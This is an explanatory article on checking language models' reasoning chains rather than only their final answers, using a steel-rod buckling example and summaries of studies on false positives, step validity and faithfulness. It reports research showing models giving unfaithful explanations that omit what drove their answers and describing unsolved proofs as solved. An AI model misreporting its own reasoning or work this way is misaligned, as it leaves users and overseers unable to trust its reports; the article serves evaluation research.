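# Checking the reasoning as well as the answer: logical consistency and omitted constraints in language-model analysis of technical problems

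## What checking the reasoning adds to checking the answer

A language model working on a problem in engineering, physics or mathematics usually writes out a series of steps, called its reasoning chain, before it gives an answer. Models write these chains mainly because doing so improves their results, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) that another model can also read the chain and look for mistakes. A person can do the same. Checking the chain helps an engineer with a new design, who has no list of correct answers to compare with.

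Most tests of models use final-answer grading, which marks the whole solution right or wrong by comparing its last result with a known answer, without checking the reasoning. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-examines six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that accept any derivation whose answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference. This kind of grading takes little work, and it can also be used for training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding models for correct final answers raised their results on AIME and HMMT, two school mathematics competitions, from poor to near the maximum within a year. It adds that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and that a proof often has no final number to mark.

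A process-level check tests the steps of a solution, not only the final answer. It can be carried out by a person, a conventional program, or a judge, which is a language model asked to assess another model's solution or one of its steps. In the experiments by Yeadon and colleagues, each judge received a physics problem and a numbered chain of steps. It reported whether the chain contained an error, which step was the first false one, and how confident it was. In one variant, the judge saw one new step at a time, without any later steps, and the whole chain was rejected if the judge rejected any step. This rule makes long chains more likely to be wrongly rejected, because every extra step is another chance of a false alarm.

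A judge can read the reasoning and still grade only the answer. *V1* (2026), a paper on models that verify their own solutions, includes a prompt that has the judge act as a contest grader and rate the final answer from 1 to 10. The judge may use the reasoning only to decide how far to trust that answer, and gives no credit for method.

Reading a model's chain of reasoning also can't establish how the model actually reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates the validity of the written steps from their faithfulness, meaning whether they reflect that process. A model might reach an answer another way and write a valid derivation afterwards. For somebody deciding whether to put a load on a structure, validity is the property to check, because a valid derivation supports the answer wherever it came from.

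### A steel rod in compression

A solid steel rod, 20 mm in diameter and 2 m long, is pinned at both ends, so the ends can rotate but cannot move sideways. The steel has a stiffness (Young's modulus, E) of 200 GPa and a yield strength of 250 MPa. A force of 10 kN, about the weight of a small car, compresses the rod along its axis. Is the rod safe?

This depends on stress, yield and buckling. Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. Yield is the point at which the metal stops springing back and starts to deform permanently. Buckling is a sudden sideways bowing of a slender member in compression, and it can happen at stresses far below yield. According to University of Washington course notes, buckling depends on the material's stiffness and the member's length and cross-sectional dimensions, not on the material's strength.

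Suppose a model writes this chain:

1. The cross-section has an area of π × 20² / 4 = 314 mm².
2. The stress is 10,000 N / 314 mm² = 31.8 MPa.
3. The steel yields at 250 MPa.
4. Since 31.8 MPa is below 250 MPa, the rod does not yield.
5. The rod is safe.

Lines 1 to 4 are true, and the margin against yield is nearly eightfold. Line 5 is false. Euler's formula gives the load at which a slender column buckles, P = π²EI/L². Here I is the second moment of area, a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the effective length, which for pinned ends is simply the length of the rod. For a round section of this diameter I = π × 20⁴ / 64 = 7,854 mm⁴, so

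P = π² × 200,000 × 7,854 / 2,000² ≈ 3,880 N, or 3.88 kN.

The load is more than two and a half times that, and the rod buckles.

Euler's formula applies only to slender members, so that condition should be checked too. Lecture notes from Purdue University (2019) set the limit where the buckling stress reaches half the yield strength. This rod's buckling stress is 12.3 MPa, well below the limit of 125 MPa, so the formula applies. The rod would yield at about 78.5 kN, some twenty times the load that buckles it. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Buckling of beam columns* (2017) warns that design by stress alone is not enough for long, thin members.

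If the load is reduced to 3 kN, the stress falls to 9.5 MPa and the same five lines, with the new numbers, reach the same conclusion. The conclusion is now true, because 3 kN happens to be below the rod's buckling load of 3.88 kN. The reasoning is no better, because the model has again left out buckling.

According to Purdue University's *Euler buckling theory* (2024), a rod's effective length depends on how its ends are supported, and it is half the real length when both ends are rigidly built in. That would raise the buckling load fourfold, to 15.5 kN, and the rod would carry the 10 kN. Whether the rod buckles therefore depends on its length, its stiffness and its pinned ends, and the model used none of the three.

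A leading model would very probably account for buckling in a problem this simple. The rod is useful because a reader can check every number by hand. Related failures still occur in harder mechanics problems. Yang and Wang (2026) warn in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* that careful arithmetic can still produce a result no engineer should receive. In their follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 steel beams loaded past collapse, although it calculated the physical limit accurately in all ten separate questions about it. Its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 20.

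### Right and wrong answers, sound and faulty reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or faulty, so there are four combinations. The rod example can illustrate each of them.

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer marked right** | 3 kN; the model checks stress and buckling. The solution passes, as it should. | 3 kN; the model checks stress only. The solution passes and the gap stays hidden. |
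| **Answer marked wrong** | 10 kN, with a question that does not specify the supports. The model assumes built-in ends and says so; the answer key assumes pins. Good work fails. | 10 kN, pinned ends; the model checks stress only. The solution fails, with no hint of where the fault lies. |

If a chain of reasoning starts from a correct reading of the problem, omits nothing and contains only valid steps, its conclusion must be true. When such a chain is marked wrong, the fault must therefore lie in the question, the answer key or the grader. This happens often. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on metal fatigue from their set because it required a maximum number of loading cycles but did not give one. The answer key was based on ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it lost the mark for something unrelated to its reasoning. Of the 99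 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

Graders also make mistakes. In one case from Ansari and colleagues, a model gave a rope tension as P/(3√6), and the automatic grader gave it zero because the key had the equivalent expression (√6/18)P. On three of the benchmarks, physicists examined 152 cases in which the original grading had failed every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol, and they blamed the model in only four. The physicists were assessing answers and not every line of working, so the count does not prove that the reasoning in the other 148 cases was sound. It does show that a failing grade on a hard benchmark is weak evidence about a model's reasoning.

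A process-level check is worthwhile because it can catch faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, which final-answer grading always misses. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of the 154 reasoning chains that reached the right answer. The other 83 chains had wrong answers, and all of them contained an error once faulty answer keys had been corrected and ambiguous questions removed.

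Whether the stress-only chain at 3 kN counts as faulty depends on the marking rule. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the earliest step that makes a false claim, and they did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete. Under that rule the 3 kN chain is not faulty, because every line in it is true, including "the rod is safe". It would be faulty only if the model also stated the general principle that a rod stressed below its yield strength is safe.

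A judge prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) leads to the same result in a different way. It tells the judge to look for ignored constraints, but to count one only if the judge can name a concrete case that changes the final answer. A solution with a correct answer and correct computations passes even if its argument is incomplete, and doubtful cases also pass. The prompt is for mathematics, but the rule is easy to apply to engineering. The judge should fail the reasoning about the rod at 10 kN, where buckling reverses the answer, and pass it at 3 kN. The leniency is meant to stop the judge from inventing errors. That trade-off seems reasonable for marking a problem set, but it is a poor one for an engineer who plans to reuse the calculation with a heavier load.

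### Four criteria for a step

Researchers have used many standards for a good reasoning step. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) grouped them into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A single step can fail more than one of these standards.

Factuality is whether the information in a step agrees with a reliable source. In the narrower sense, that source is the problem statement, so the step must use the numbers and constraints given there. The wider sense also covers any outside knowledge the step relies on. The rod chain does well in both senses, because its diameter, load and yield strength match the problem statement and stress is force over area. A model that took the 20 mm diameter as the radius would fail. No line of the chain misstates the length or end supports given in the question, though a strict marker might expect the chain to address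 them.

A step is valid if it contains no logical error. Lee and Hockenmaier found two versions of this definition in use. In one, the earlier steps must entail the new step or, in a looser form, not contradict it. In the other, which is more common in mathematics, the calculation or inference must be correct. The arithmetic in lines 1 and 2 is correct, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3.

A step is coherent if it uses only what earlier steps have supplied. If a model writes "next, we add 42 to 16" and nobody can tell where the 42 came from, the step is incoherent. Line 2 of the rod chain is coherent because it uses the area from line 1. If the two lines were swapped, the stress calculation would still be correct, but it would come before the area it needs and so be incoherent. Lee and Hockenmaier call this criterion inherently subjective, because human annotators disagree about which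 steps a writer may leave out.

A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct final answer. This can mean that the step belongs to a correct solution, as the stress calculation does, because a full analysis of the rod would include it at either load. Utility can also be measured statistically, by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. By that measure, lines 1 to 4 could score well at 3 kN and badly at 10 kN with the same method and omission, so the score would reflect the size of the load more than the quality of the step.

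The rod buckles, but a checker who applies these criteria one line at a time will find nothing wrong with lines 1 to 4 as statements, because none of them mentions buckling. Together, the lines cover only one of the two ways this rod can fail. To find the omission, the checker has to set the chain of reasoning aside, work out what "safe" requires of a slender rod in compression, and then see which of those requirements the model addressed.

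Line 5 can also be checked as a step, and a judge that required strict entailment would reject it, because "does not yield" does not entail "safe". But that judge would also reject almost every other step, because ordinary technical writing routinely relies on unstated premises. Line 2, for example, assumes that the force is spread evenly over the cross-section. A usable judge has to accept most such gaps, so whether it rejects line 5 depends on whether it considers buckling, which requires knowledge from outside the chain. Under the looser version of validity, where a step need only avoid contradicting earlier ones, line 5 passes at both loads. A checker that treats line 5 as the final answer, and only the lines before it as steps, will never apply a step criterion to it.

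A checker can ask several questions about a chain of reasoning, including whether each step follows from the ones before it and whether anything is missing. For the rod at 10 kN, the steps follow up to line 4, but there is a leap between lines 4 and 5. A leap is a move to a conclusion that needs a step or premise the model has not given. At 3 kN, the true statement that the load is below the buckling load would fill the gap, but at 10 kN no true statement would.

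The solution obeys the laws of physics as far as it goes. The units are right and the forces balance, since a perfectly straight rod under 10 kN is in equilibrium. But that equilibrium is unstable, so the slightest disturbance makes the rod buckle. Buckling is an omitted constraint, a condition that the conclusion depends on but that no line of the solution states or tests. The solution omits it at 3 kN as well as at 10 kN.

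## Correct answers with faulty reasoning

The stress-only reasoning about the steel rod reaches a correct conclusion at 3 kN because the load happens to be small. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer when two errors cancel or an error is too small to change the result. The model may also reproduce the answer from its training data, correct a mistake later without saying so, or do part of the work without writing it down. These cases range from a good argument with a small flaw to no argument at all, so their number is a poor measure of their severity.

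In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a solution with a correct answer but faulty reasoning a false positive, because final-answer grading wrongly passes it. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a check rejects sound work.

### How a faulty chain reaches the right answer

Among the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues checked, two were right by luck. In one, the model had to say which group of properties a mute on a violin's bridge changes, and whether the last property in the group goes up or down. That property was a resonance frequency, but the model reasoned about an amplitude, which falls, so it answered "down". This was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too.

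The other lucky solution was to a problem about a theory with extra dimensions of space. The problem asked how many of the theory's characteristic values, called eigenvalues, lie below 14. The model's solution incorrectly treated the non-zero eigenvalues as exactly equal pairs. The two relevant ones are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the solution's total of three, which includes zero, was still correct. With a threshold of 11.8, the correct total would have been two, but assuming equal pairs would have given either one or three.

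In *Multi-Physics*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,412 illustrated multiple-choice questions from Chinese physics exams and had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash mark every reasoning step right or wrong. One high-school mechanics problem involved a rope and two bodies that start in equilibrium. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet both analysed the equilibrium correctly, but o4-mini then assumed that the tension in the rope cannot change suddenly, and all its later steps were wrong.

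That assumption is true of a spring, whose force depends on how far it is stretched. An ideal rope does not stretch, and its tension can change instantly. If a horizontal thread holds a weight aside so that the string supporting it is 60° from the vertical, the tension in the string is twice the weight. When the thread is cut, the tension immediately drops to half the weight.

Claude-4-Sonnet made two other mistakes, which together led it to the correct option. It assumed that A and B accelerate at the same rate, and it got the direction of the vertical force on A wrong. Final-answer grading gives this solution full marks, although a student who handed it in would have misunderstood how the bodies move. Multiple choice makes it easier for faulty reasoning to reach a correct answer, because the mistakes only have to lead to the right letter rather than the right number.

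Another result from the same benchmark suggests that this was not an isolated case. When Luo and colleagues removed the pictures, Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored 48.2% on the questions about linear motion, but the judge accepted only 41% of its steps. If every right answer had come from wholly correct steps, the share of accepted steps could hardly be lower than the score. The evidence is rough, because the scoring gave half marks for partly correct choices and the judge was one of the 20 models being tested.

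Errors that cancel are easiest to see in arithmetic. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, an invalid method that gives the correct answer, 1/4. Yeadon and colleagues found a subtler case in quantum theory, where a model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a formula. The factor was either plus or minus one, so it became one when the halves were multiplied together, and the final expression was correct.

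Often the answer is correct without any errors cancelling, because it is not sensitive to the mistake. Suppose a model does check the rod for buckling, but uses the polar second moment of area, which measures resistance to twisting and, for a round rod, is twice the value for bending. The model would calculate a buckling load of 7.75 kN instead of 3.88 kN. It would still correctly predict that the rod fails at 10 kN and holds at 3 kN, and in those two cases only a comparison with a worked derivation would expose the mistake. At 5 kN, the model would wrongly predict that the rod holds.

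In a study by Mang and colleagues, four annotators reviewed competition mathematics solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had learned only from final answers. They identified six kinds of faulty reasoning behind its correct answers.

| Fault behind a correct answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
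| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| General rule drawn from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | The correct expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption that happens to fit | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error with no effect on the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

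In two of these rows, the division and the triangle, the model relied on a condition that it never checked but that happened to hold, as with the rod at 3 kN. Together, these two rows make up 52 of the 131 faults, more than any other type of failure in the list.

A model can also state something false and later correct it. In one solution that Yeadon and colleagues describe, the model had to find the largest possible value of a certain rank, a whole number that measures the complexity of a quantum process. It first claimed that the rank of one part was one. Several steps later it calculated the same rank correctly, got a different number, and went on to reach the correct bound. The false claim remained in the solution, but the final derivation did not use it. Such errors can mislead anyone who reuses an intermediate result. If a model writes the rod's second moment of area as 15,708 mm⁴ and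 switches without comment to the correct 7,854 mm⁴ in the next line, the buckling load will be right, but an engineer who copies the earlier figure into another calculation will introduce an error there.

Miracle steps are the hardest to interpret, because the reader cannot tell where the answer came from. In an example from Mang and colleagues, a model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a complicated equation for all positive whole numbers n. It tried two pairs, rejected them, and then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It tested this pair only at n = 1 but declared it a solution for every n. While arguing that no other solution exists, it calculated f(f(n)) as n², although it is n. Final-answer grading accepted the response despite these errors.

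The model might have memorized that answer. It might equally have guessed it, since f(n) = n is one of the simplest functions and a practised contestant would try it early. Or it might have done some useful work internally that it didn't write down.

To test for memorization, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, with no written steps, and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the test set, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had earlier produced a miracle step, and 63% for problems where its reasoning had other faults. In AIME, one of the competitions they used, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

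The model clearly had some access to answers without writing out any reasoning. Memory of published problems is a likely reason, though Mang and colleagues don't claim more than that. Having the answer among 64 candidates is also much weaker than knowing it. For one problem whose answer is 809, the list included 1012, 675, 1350 and 808. The count included only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% probably comes from only a few problems.

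### How often it happens

The best evidence on leading models comes from Yeadon and colleagues. They took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and kept those that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer. Excluding multiple-choice questions makes a lucky guess less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the 79 questions that passed the team's review, producing 237 solutions with no deliberately planted errors.

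As the first section mentioned, 154 solutions had the right answer and 24 of those contained a false step, or 16%. The 24 break down as follows:

- In eight, the error was in an approach that the model was only exploring, or the model repaired it before the conclusion.
- In seven, the false statement was a side remark that the question did not need. One model described the phase of a transmitted wave wrongly when the question asked only for its amplitude.
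- In seven, a numerical or algebraic slip left the answer unchanged.
- In two, the argument for the answer really failed. These are the violin and the eigenvalues.

The figure of 24 is relevant to whether any statement in the chain is false, while the two cases are relevant to whether the conclusion has proper support. Those two cases are about 1% of the correct answers, and Yeadon and colleagues present them as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such luck is.

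The count of 24 is itself uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models separately debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Where both sets of labels existed, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. The lead author decided 16 of the 24 cases. The labellers also knew the correct answers, which may have made them less suspicious of reasoning that reached those answers. If so, the true number is higher. The judges in the study also missed many of these errors.

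The count also depends on the answer key. The team corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions it kept, because of the faulty reference answers described earlier. Without those corrections, a model whose wrong answer matched the key would have been marked correct.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that a model must answer from a passage of text. Some questions were about facts spread over several Wikipedia passages, and others came from logic exams. They call a reasoning step unfaithful if it contradicts the passage or adds something that the passage neither states nor implies. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

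That figure has a different denominator, because it is the share of faulty chains that still reach the correct answer. The comparable figure for the physics solutions is 24 out of 107, or 22%. The researchers also wanted difficult cases, so they picked the 437 chains in the test set because three judges had disagreed about them, and their rate does not represent ordinary use. Human annotators labelled every step and agreed well with one another, so it is a reasonably solid finding that chains with a faulty step very often still reach the correct answer in this kind of task.

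*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, with tasks that require a decision under written rules, such as whether a contract permits something or whether a benefit applies. In one example, two responses both correctly reject a claim. One gives a missed deadline as the reason, although a valid waiver had removed the deadline. The other mentions the waiver and rejects the claim because it falls outside the coverage, which is the reason anyone appealing the decision would need.

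Each case in the benchmark has at least one reference list of the grounds a full justification must contain. A language model first extracts the response's claims. An ordinary program then checks whether the response used the right rules, judged each required condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence, combined them properly and reached the right decision. A justification is complete only if it passes all five checks against the same reference list, so it can fail even when every statement in it is true.

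Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete justifications. Without the check on how the conditions were combined, the average fell only to 35.7%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the automatic procedure rejected some complete justifications. In a human review of 360 responses, it passed only 78.5% of the justifications that reviewers considered complete, and reviewers agreed with 92.7% of its passes.

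At 3 kN, the chain of reasoning based only on stress passes under Yeadon and colleagues' rule but would fail this test, because a list of required grounds for "the rod is safe" would include buckling.

### Proofs and inequalities in 2025

Mathematicians had reason to worry about this earlier, because the argument is usually what matters in mathematics. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, turned olympiad-style inequality proofs into questions with short answers. A simple example is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A model that tries only a = b = 1 gets C = 2, which is correct, but it has skipped the hard part of the problem, which is proving that the inequality with C = 2 holds for every other positive a and b.

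Four judges, each a language model with its own instructions, examined the steps of every solution:

- The toy-case judge looked for general conclusions that rest on particular numbers, as in the example above.
- The logical-gap judge looked for missing transitions and unsupported claims.
- The approximation judge looked for rounded values, such as 1.414 for √2, that affected the derivation.
- The computation judge extracted the arithmetic and ran it as computer code.

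A solution passed only if its answer was right and none of the four judges found a fault. On 80 solutions that people had also marked, the computation judge agreed with the human marks 71% of the time, and the other three judges agreed with them between 91% and 96% of the time.

Across 29 models, the average score fell from 43.0% when only answers were graded to 5.0% when the steps were graded too. xAI's Grok 3 mini fell the most, from 71.5% to 6.0%. The judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of all solutions but arithmetic errors in only 6.8%.

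OpenAI's GPT-5 leads the leaderboard for this benchmark, IneqMath, with 66.5% on answers alone and 47.0% when the steps are also graded. Grok 4 has the highest answer score, 76.0%, but drops to 8.0% with steps graded, a larger fall than any in the original paper. The newest model listed dates from August 2025, so the leaderboard is not a guide to current models.

A model is much less likely to earn marks by luck on problems that ask for a full proof. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, shortly after their release, and had former olympiad contestants mark the proofs. The best model got about 30% of the points, and seven got less than 5%. At the time, leading models rivalled top human contestants in competitions that mark only a final numerical answer. The models' responses almost always described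 the problem as solved.

One of the models, QwQ, reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer, the reverse of the other errors in this section. It worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, then gave "2" as its final answer, apparently because it treated the problem as having a single number as its answer.

Models have improved greatly since then. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best model in a test of research-level problems had solved six or seven out of ten basically correctly. The 2025 scores still show how much worse a model's arguments can be than its answers, but they are out of date as failure rates for current models.

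### Why the rates differ

The figures are easier to compare as a share of correct answers. For the inequality problems, that share is the fall in the score divided by the score on answers alone.

| Source | Task and models | What counts as a fault | Correct answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Hard physics, three leading models of 2026 | Any false statement | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same solutions | Failure of the argument for the answer | 1% |
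| Zhao and colleagues | Decisions under written rules, six open models | Any required ground missing or wrong | 25% to 77%, average 40% |
| IneqMath | Inequalities, GPT-5 | Any gap, toy case, rough approximation or miscalculation | 29% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Inequalities, Grok 3 mini | The same | 92% |

Much of the spread comes from how strict the marking is. The physics solutions show this best because only the strictness changes. Counting every false statement gives 24 cases. Ignoring errors in explored or repaired passages leaves 16, also ignoring those in side remarks leaves nine, and ignoring harmless slips as well leaves two.

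The marking rules also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, which would excuse many of the physics cases, but they counted a jump over essential steps as a fault. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as a fault if the claim was true. The two teams would therefore disagree about both a chain with one harmless slip and a chain with one large gap in the reasoning.

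Some questions are easier than others to answer correctly with faulty reasoning. A model can reach the right yes-or-no decision about a contract through many lines of reasoning, but it is less likely to reach an exact physical quantity through a faulty one. For an inequality, a few trial values often reveal the answer without proving it, so a model can answer correctly without a proof. The rod problem concerns a physical system, but asking whether the rod is safe allows only two answers. Asking for the greatest load that the rod can carry would have exposed the missing buckling check, because the stress-only method would give 78.5 kN instead of 3.88 kN.

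Stronger models' correct answers are generally less likely to rest on faulty reasoning. In each of the three model families that Zhao and colleagues tested, the larger model less often gave a correct answer with incomplete justification, though in one family the rate fell only from 25.4% to 24.8%. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on faulty reasoning, and gave them to larger models. GPT-5 had faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers, and o4-mini behind 12 of 25. These rates are not typical because of how the team chose the problems, but the comparison between models is fair. A high answer score does not guarantee careful reasoning, as Grok 4 shows.

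A drop in percentage points can also be misleading. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write at most 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per inequality problem, checking its reasoning as well as its answers lowered its score by one point, from 7.0% to 6.0%. With 30,000 tokens, the score fell by 24.5 points, from 68.0% to 43.5%. The model had few correct answers to lose under the tighter limit, so the difference between the two drops overstates how much worse its reasoning was with 30,000 tokens.

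Many tests let a model try a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt gives the right answer. Each attempt is another chance to reach that answer through faulty reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that faulty solutions affect this scoring method more than others. Generating many solutions and picking the best with a scoring model did not fix this.

### Whether the argument is sound and whether the model used it

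A model may not have reached its answer in the way it describes. This does not affect how well the written argument supports the answer, but it matters for predicting the model's next answer.

Suppose a model concludes that a rod is safe at 3 kN based only on its low stress, then writes a full derivation that includes buckling. An engineer can accept the conclusion about this rod but should not assume that the model will account for buckling next time.

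Suppose the model writes the stress-only chain of reasoning, and that this is exactly how it got its answer. The chain is incomplete as an argument, but it accurately describes what the model did. It is also useful, because a reader can predict from it that the same model will approve the rod at 10 kN.

Pham and colleagues similarly distinguish steps that the supplied text supports from steps that reflect the model's own process, and they point out that a step can have either property without the other. Their labels, like those in the other studies above, record only whether the text supports a step. The rate of unsupported steps is therefore not evidence of whether models accurately report how they work.

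Two papers from 2023 tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others, which suggests that how much the answer depended on the written steps varied by task.

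*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studies how three fairly small models settle on one answer to logic puzzles that have several correct solutions. The researchers cut the written reasoning at different points, let the model continue from each cut, and measured how often it still reached the same final answer. That rate rose over much of the reasoning and jumped where the model first tried a possible assignment. In these puzzles, then, the models had not fixed their answer before they began to write.

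This doesn't contradict Mang and colleagues' evidence that models remember answers. A model may have seen the one answer to a published competition problem, whereas a puzzle with several solutions lets it choose among them. *Many Solutions, One Answer* also warns that such measurements describe the written reasoning and do not establish how the models compute their answers.

A model's written reasoning may increasingly differ from the process that produces its answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models solve a growing number of hard problems without any visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (not the team that studied false positives) found in November 2026 that this ability grows as pretraining improves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A sound derivation from such a model is weaker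 evidence of how it will handle a different problem.

An engineer can better predict a model's answers by changing the problem and asking again. Halving the rod's length to 1 m raises its buckling load to 15.5 kN, so under 10 kN the 2 m rod buckles and the 1 m rod does not, although the stress is the same in both. A model that checks only stress will call both safe, even if its explanations mention buckling. This test is worthwhile because, in Yang and Wang's beam tests, Opus 5 could calculate the limit but still accepted nearly every overloaded beam.

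## Whether each step follows from the ones before it

Changing the problem and asking again tests a model's method, but someone has to check a particular solution line by line to find out whether its reasoning is valid.

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the problem, earlier steps and accepted knowledge. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in their instructions to the mathematicians who labelled the data for *Hard2Verify*. The instructions require a step's calculations to be right and each of its conclusions to be deducible from the problem statement and correct earlier steps. If the step uses a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold in the problem, and the step must apply the result correctly. If a step claims that a second case works like the first, the mathematician must confirm that it does.

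The rule about theorems matters in engineering too. Suppose the steel rod were only 200 mm long. Euler's formula would give a buckling load of 388 kN. But the stress at that load would be about 1,235 MPa, nearly five times the yield strength, so the rod would already have yielded at 78.5 kN. Euler's formula doesn't apply to a rod this short, so a model that used it would be taking an invalid step even if its arithmetic were correct.

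A step can be invalid even when its statement is true, as with "the rod is safe" at 3 kN. Teams differ on how to mark a false statement that follows validly from an earlier false one.

A step can also read well without following from anything before it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) use a problem about a collector who has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and must find the number of trucks. They had a model write a deliberately circular solution that appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the answer must be 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, gave the solution full marks and treated the invented principles as a matter of style. That verdict is easier to defend than Sun and colleagues allow, because one sentence in the solution notes that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is enough to confirm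 the answer.

### Steps and the links between them

A solution must be divided into steps before a judge can mark each one. Pandit and colleagues let the models that wrote the solutions make these divisions, and discarded solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. The divisions affect how precisely a judge can locate an error. If a model combined lines 2 to 4 of the rod chain into one step, a judge could reject that step without showing whether the stress, the yield strength or the comparison was wrong.

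*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) allows each step only one conclusion and separates it from its justification. A solution then becomes a graph in which each given fact or conclusion is a point, with an arrow from it to every conclusion that uses it. No path of arrows may lead back to where it started, because a conclusion can't be part of its own proof. Mathematicians call such a graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

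Their worked example is to count the whole numbers k from −300 to 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution x. Only positive numbers have real logarithms, so x must be greater than 1 and k greater than 0. The equation gives (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. The minus sign would make x less than 1, so each positive k gives one solution and the answer is 300. A faulty solution omits the condition on x, keeps both roots, and concludes that there are always two solutions, which gives an answer of 0. The graph makes this fault easy to locate because the step that chooses between the roots needs an arrow from the missing condition.

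Zhang and colleagues call a solution logically closed if each conclusion except the last is used in a later step. If the last conclusion is also correct, they call the solution perfect reasoning. Suppose a model claims there are two roots, abandons that claim and then reaches the correct answer, 300. Its reasoning isn't perfect, because no later step uses the claim. In their tests, this kind of exploration raised the share of correct answers, while rates of perfect reasoning stayed comparable across models.

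The definition of perfect reasoning is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't require each inference to be sound. In the stress-only chain at 3 kN, the model uses the area to calculate the stress, compares the stress with the yield strength, and bases its verdict on that comparison. It uses every line and the answer is right, so the chain meets the definition. The chain would fail if the model added a line noting that the rod is 2 m long, since no later line uses the length. That failure would be useful, because an engineer might then ask why the length made no difference.

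### Steps built on an earlier mistake

In the earlier rod example, the model checks for buckling with twice the correct second moment of area and calculates 7.75 kN from it without an arithmetic error. Markers can agree that the starting figure is wrong but disagree about whether the step that uses it is also wrong.

Pandit and colleagues count that step wrong as well. In their guide's example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. They mark both steps wrong, although the addition in the second is right. Under the other rule, which examiners call "error carried forward", the marker accepts the 3 and marks the second step correct because 3 + 5 is 8.

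The better rule depends on what the reader needs. The strict rule is better for deciding which results are safe to use, because 7.75 kN is wrong even if the arithmetic was right. Marking each step on its own terms is more useful for repairing the solution, since it identifies the one line that needs fixing. It also gives a fairer count of mistakes. The annotators for Hard2Verify marked 780 of 1,860 steps wrong, but one early mistake can make every step that depends on it wrong, so the number of separate mistakes must be smaller. A dependency graph helps under either rule because it shows which steps a mistake affects. For example, the rod's stress doesn't depend on the second moment of area, so that part of the solution is unaffected.

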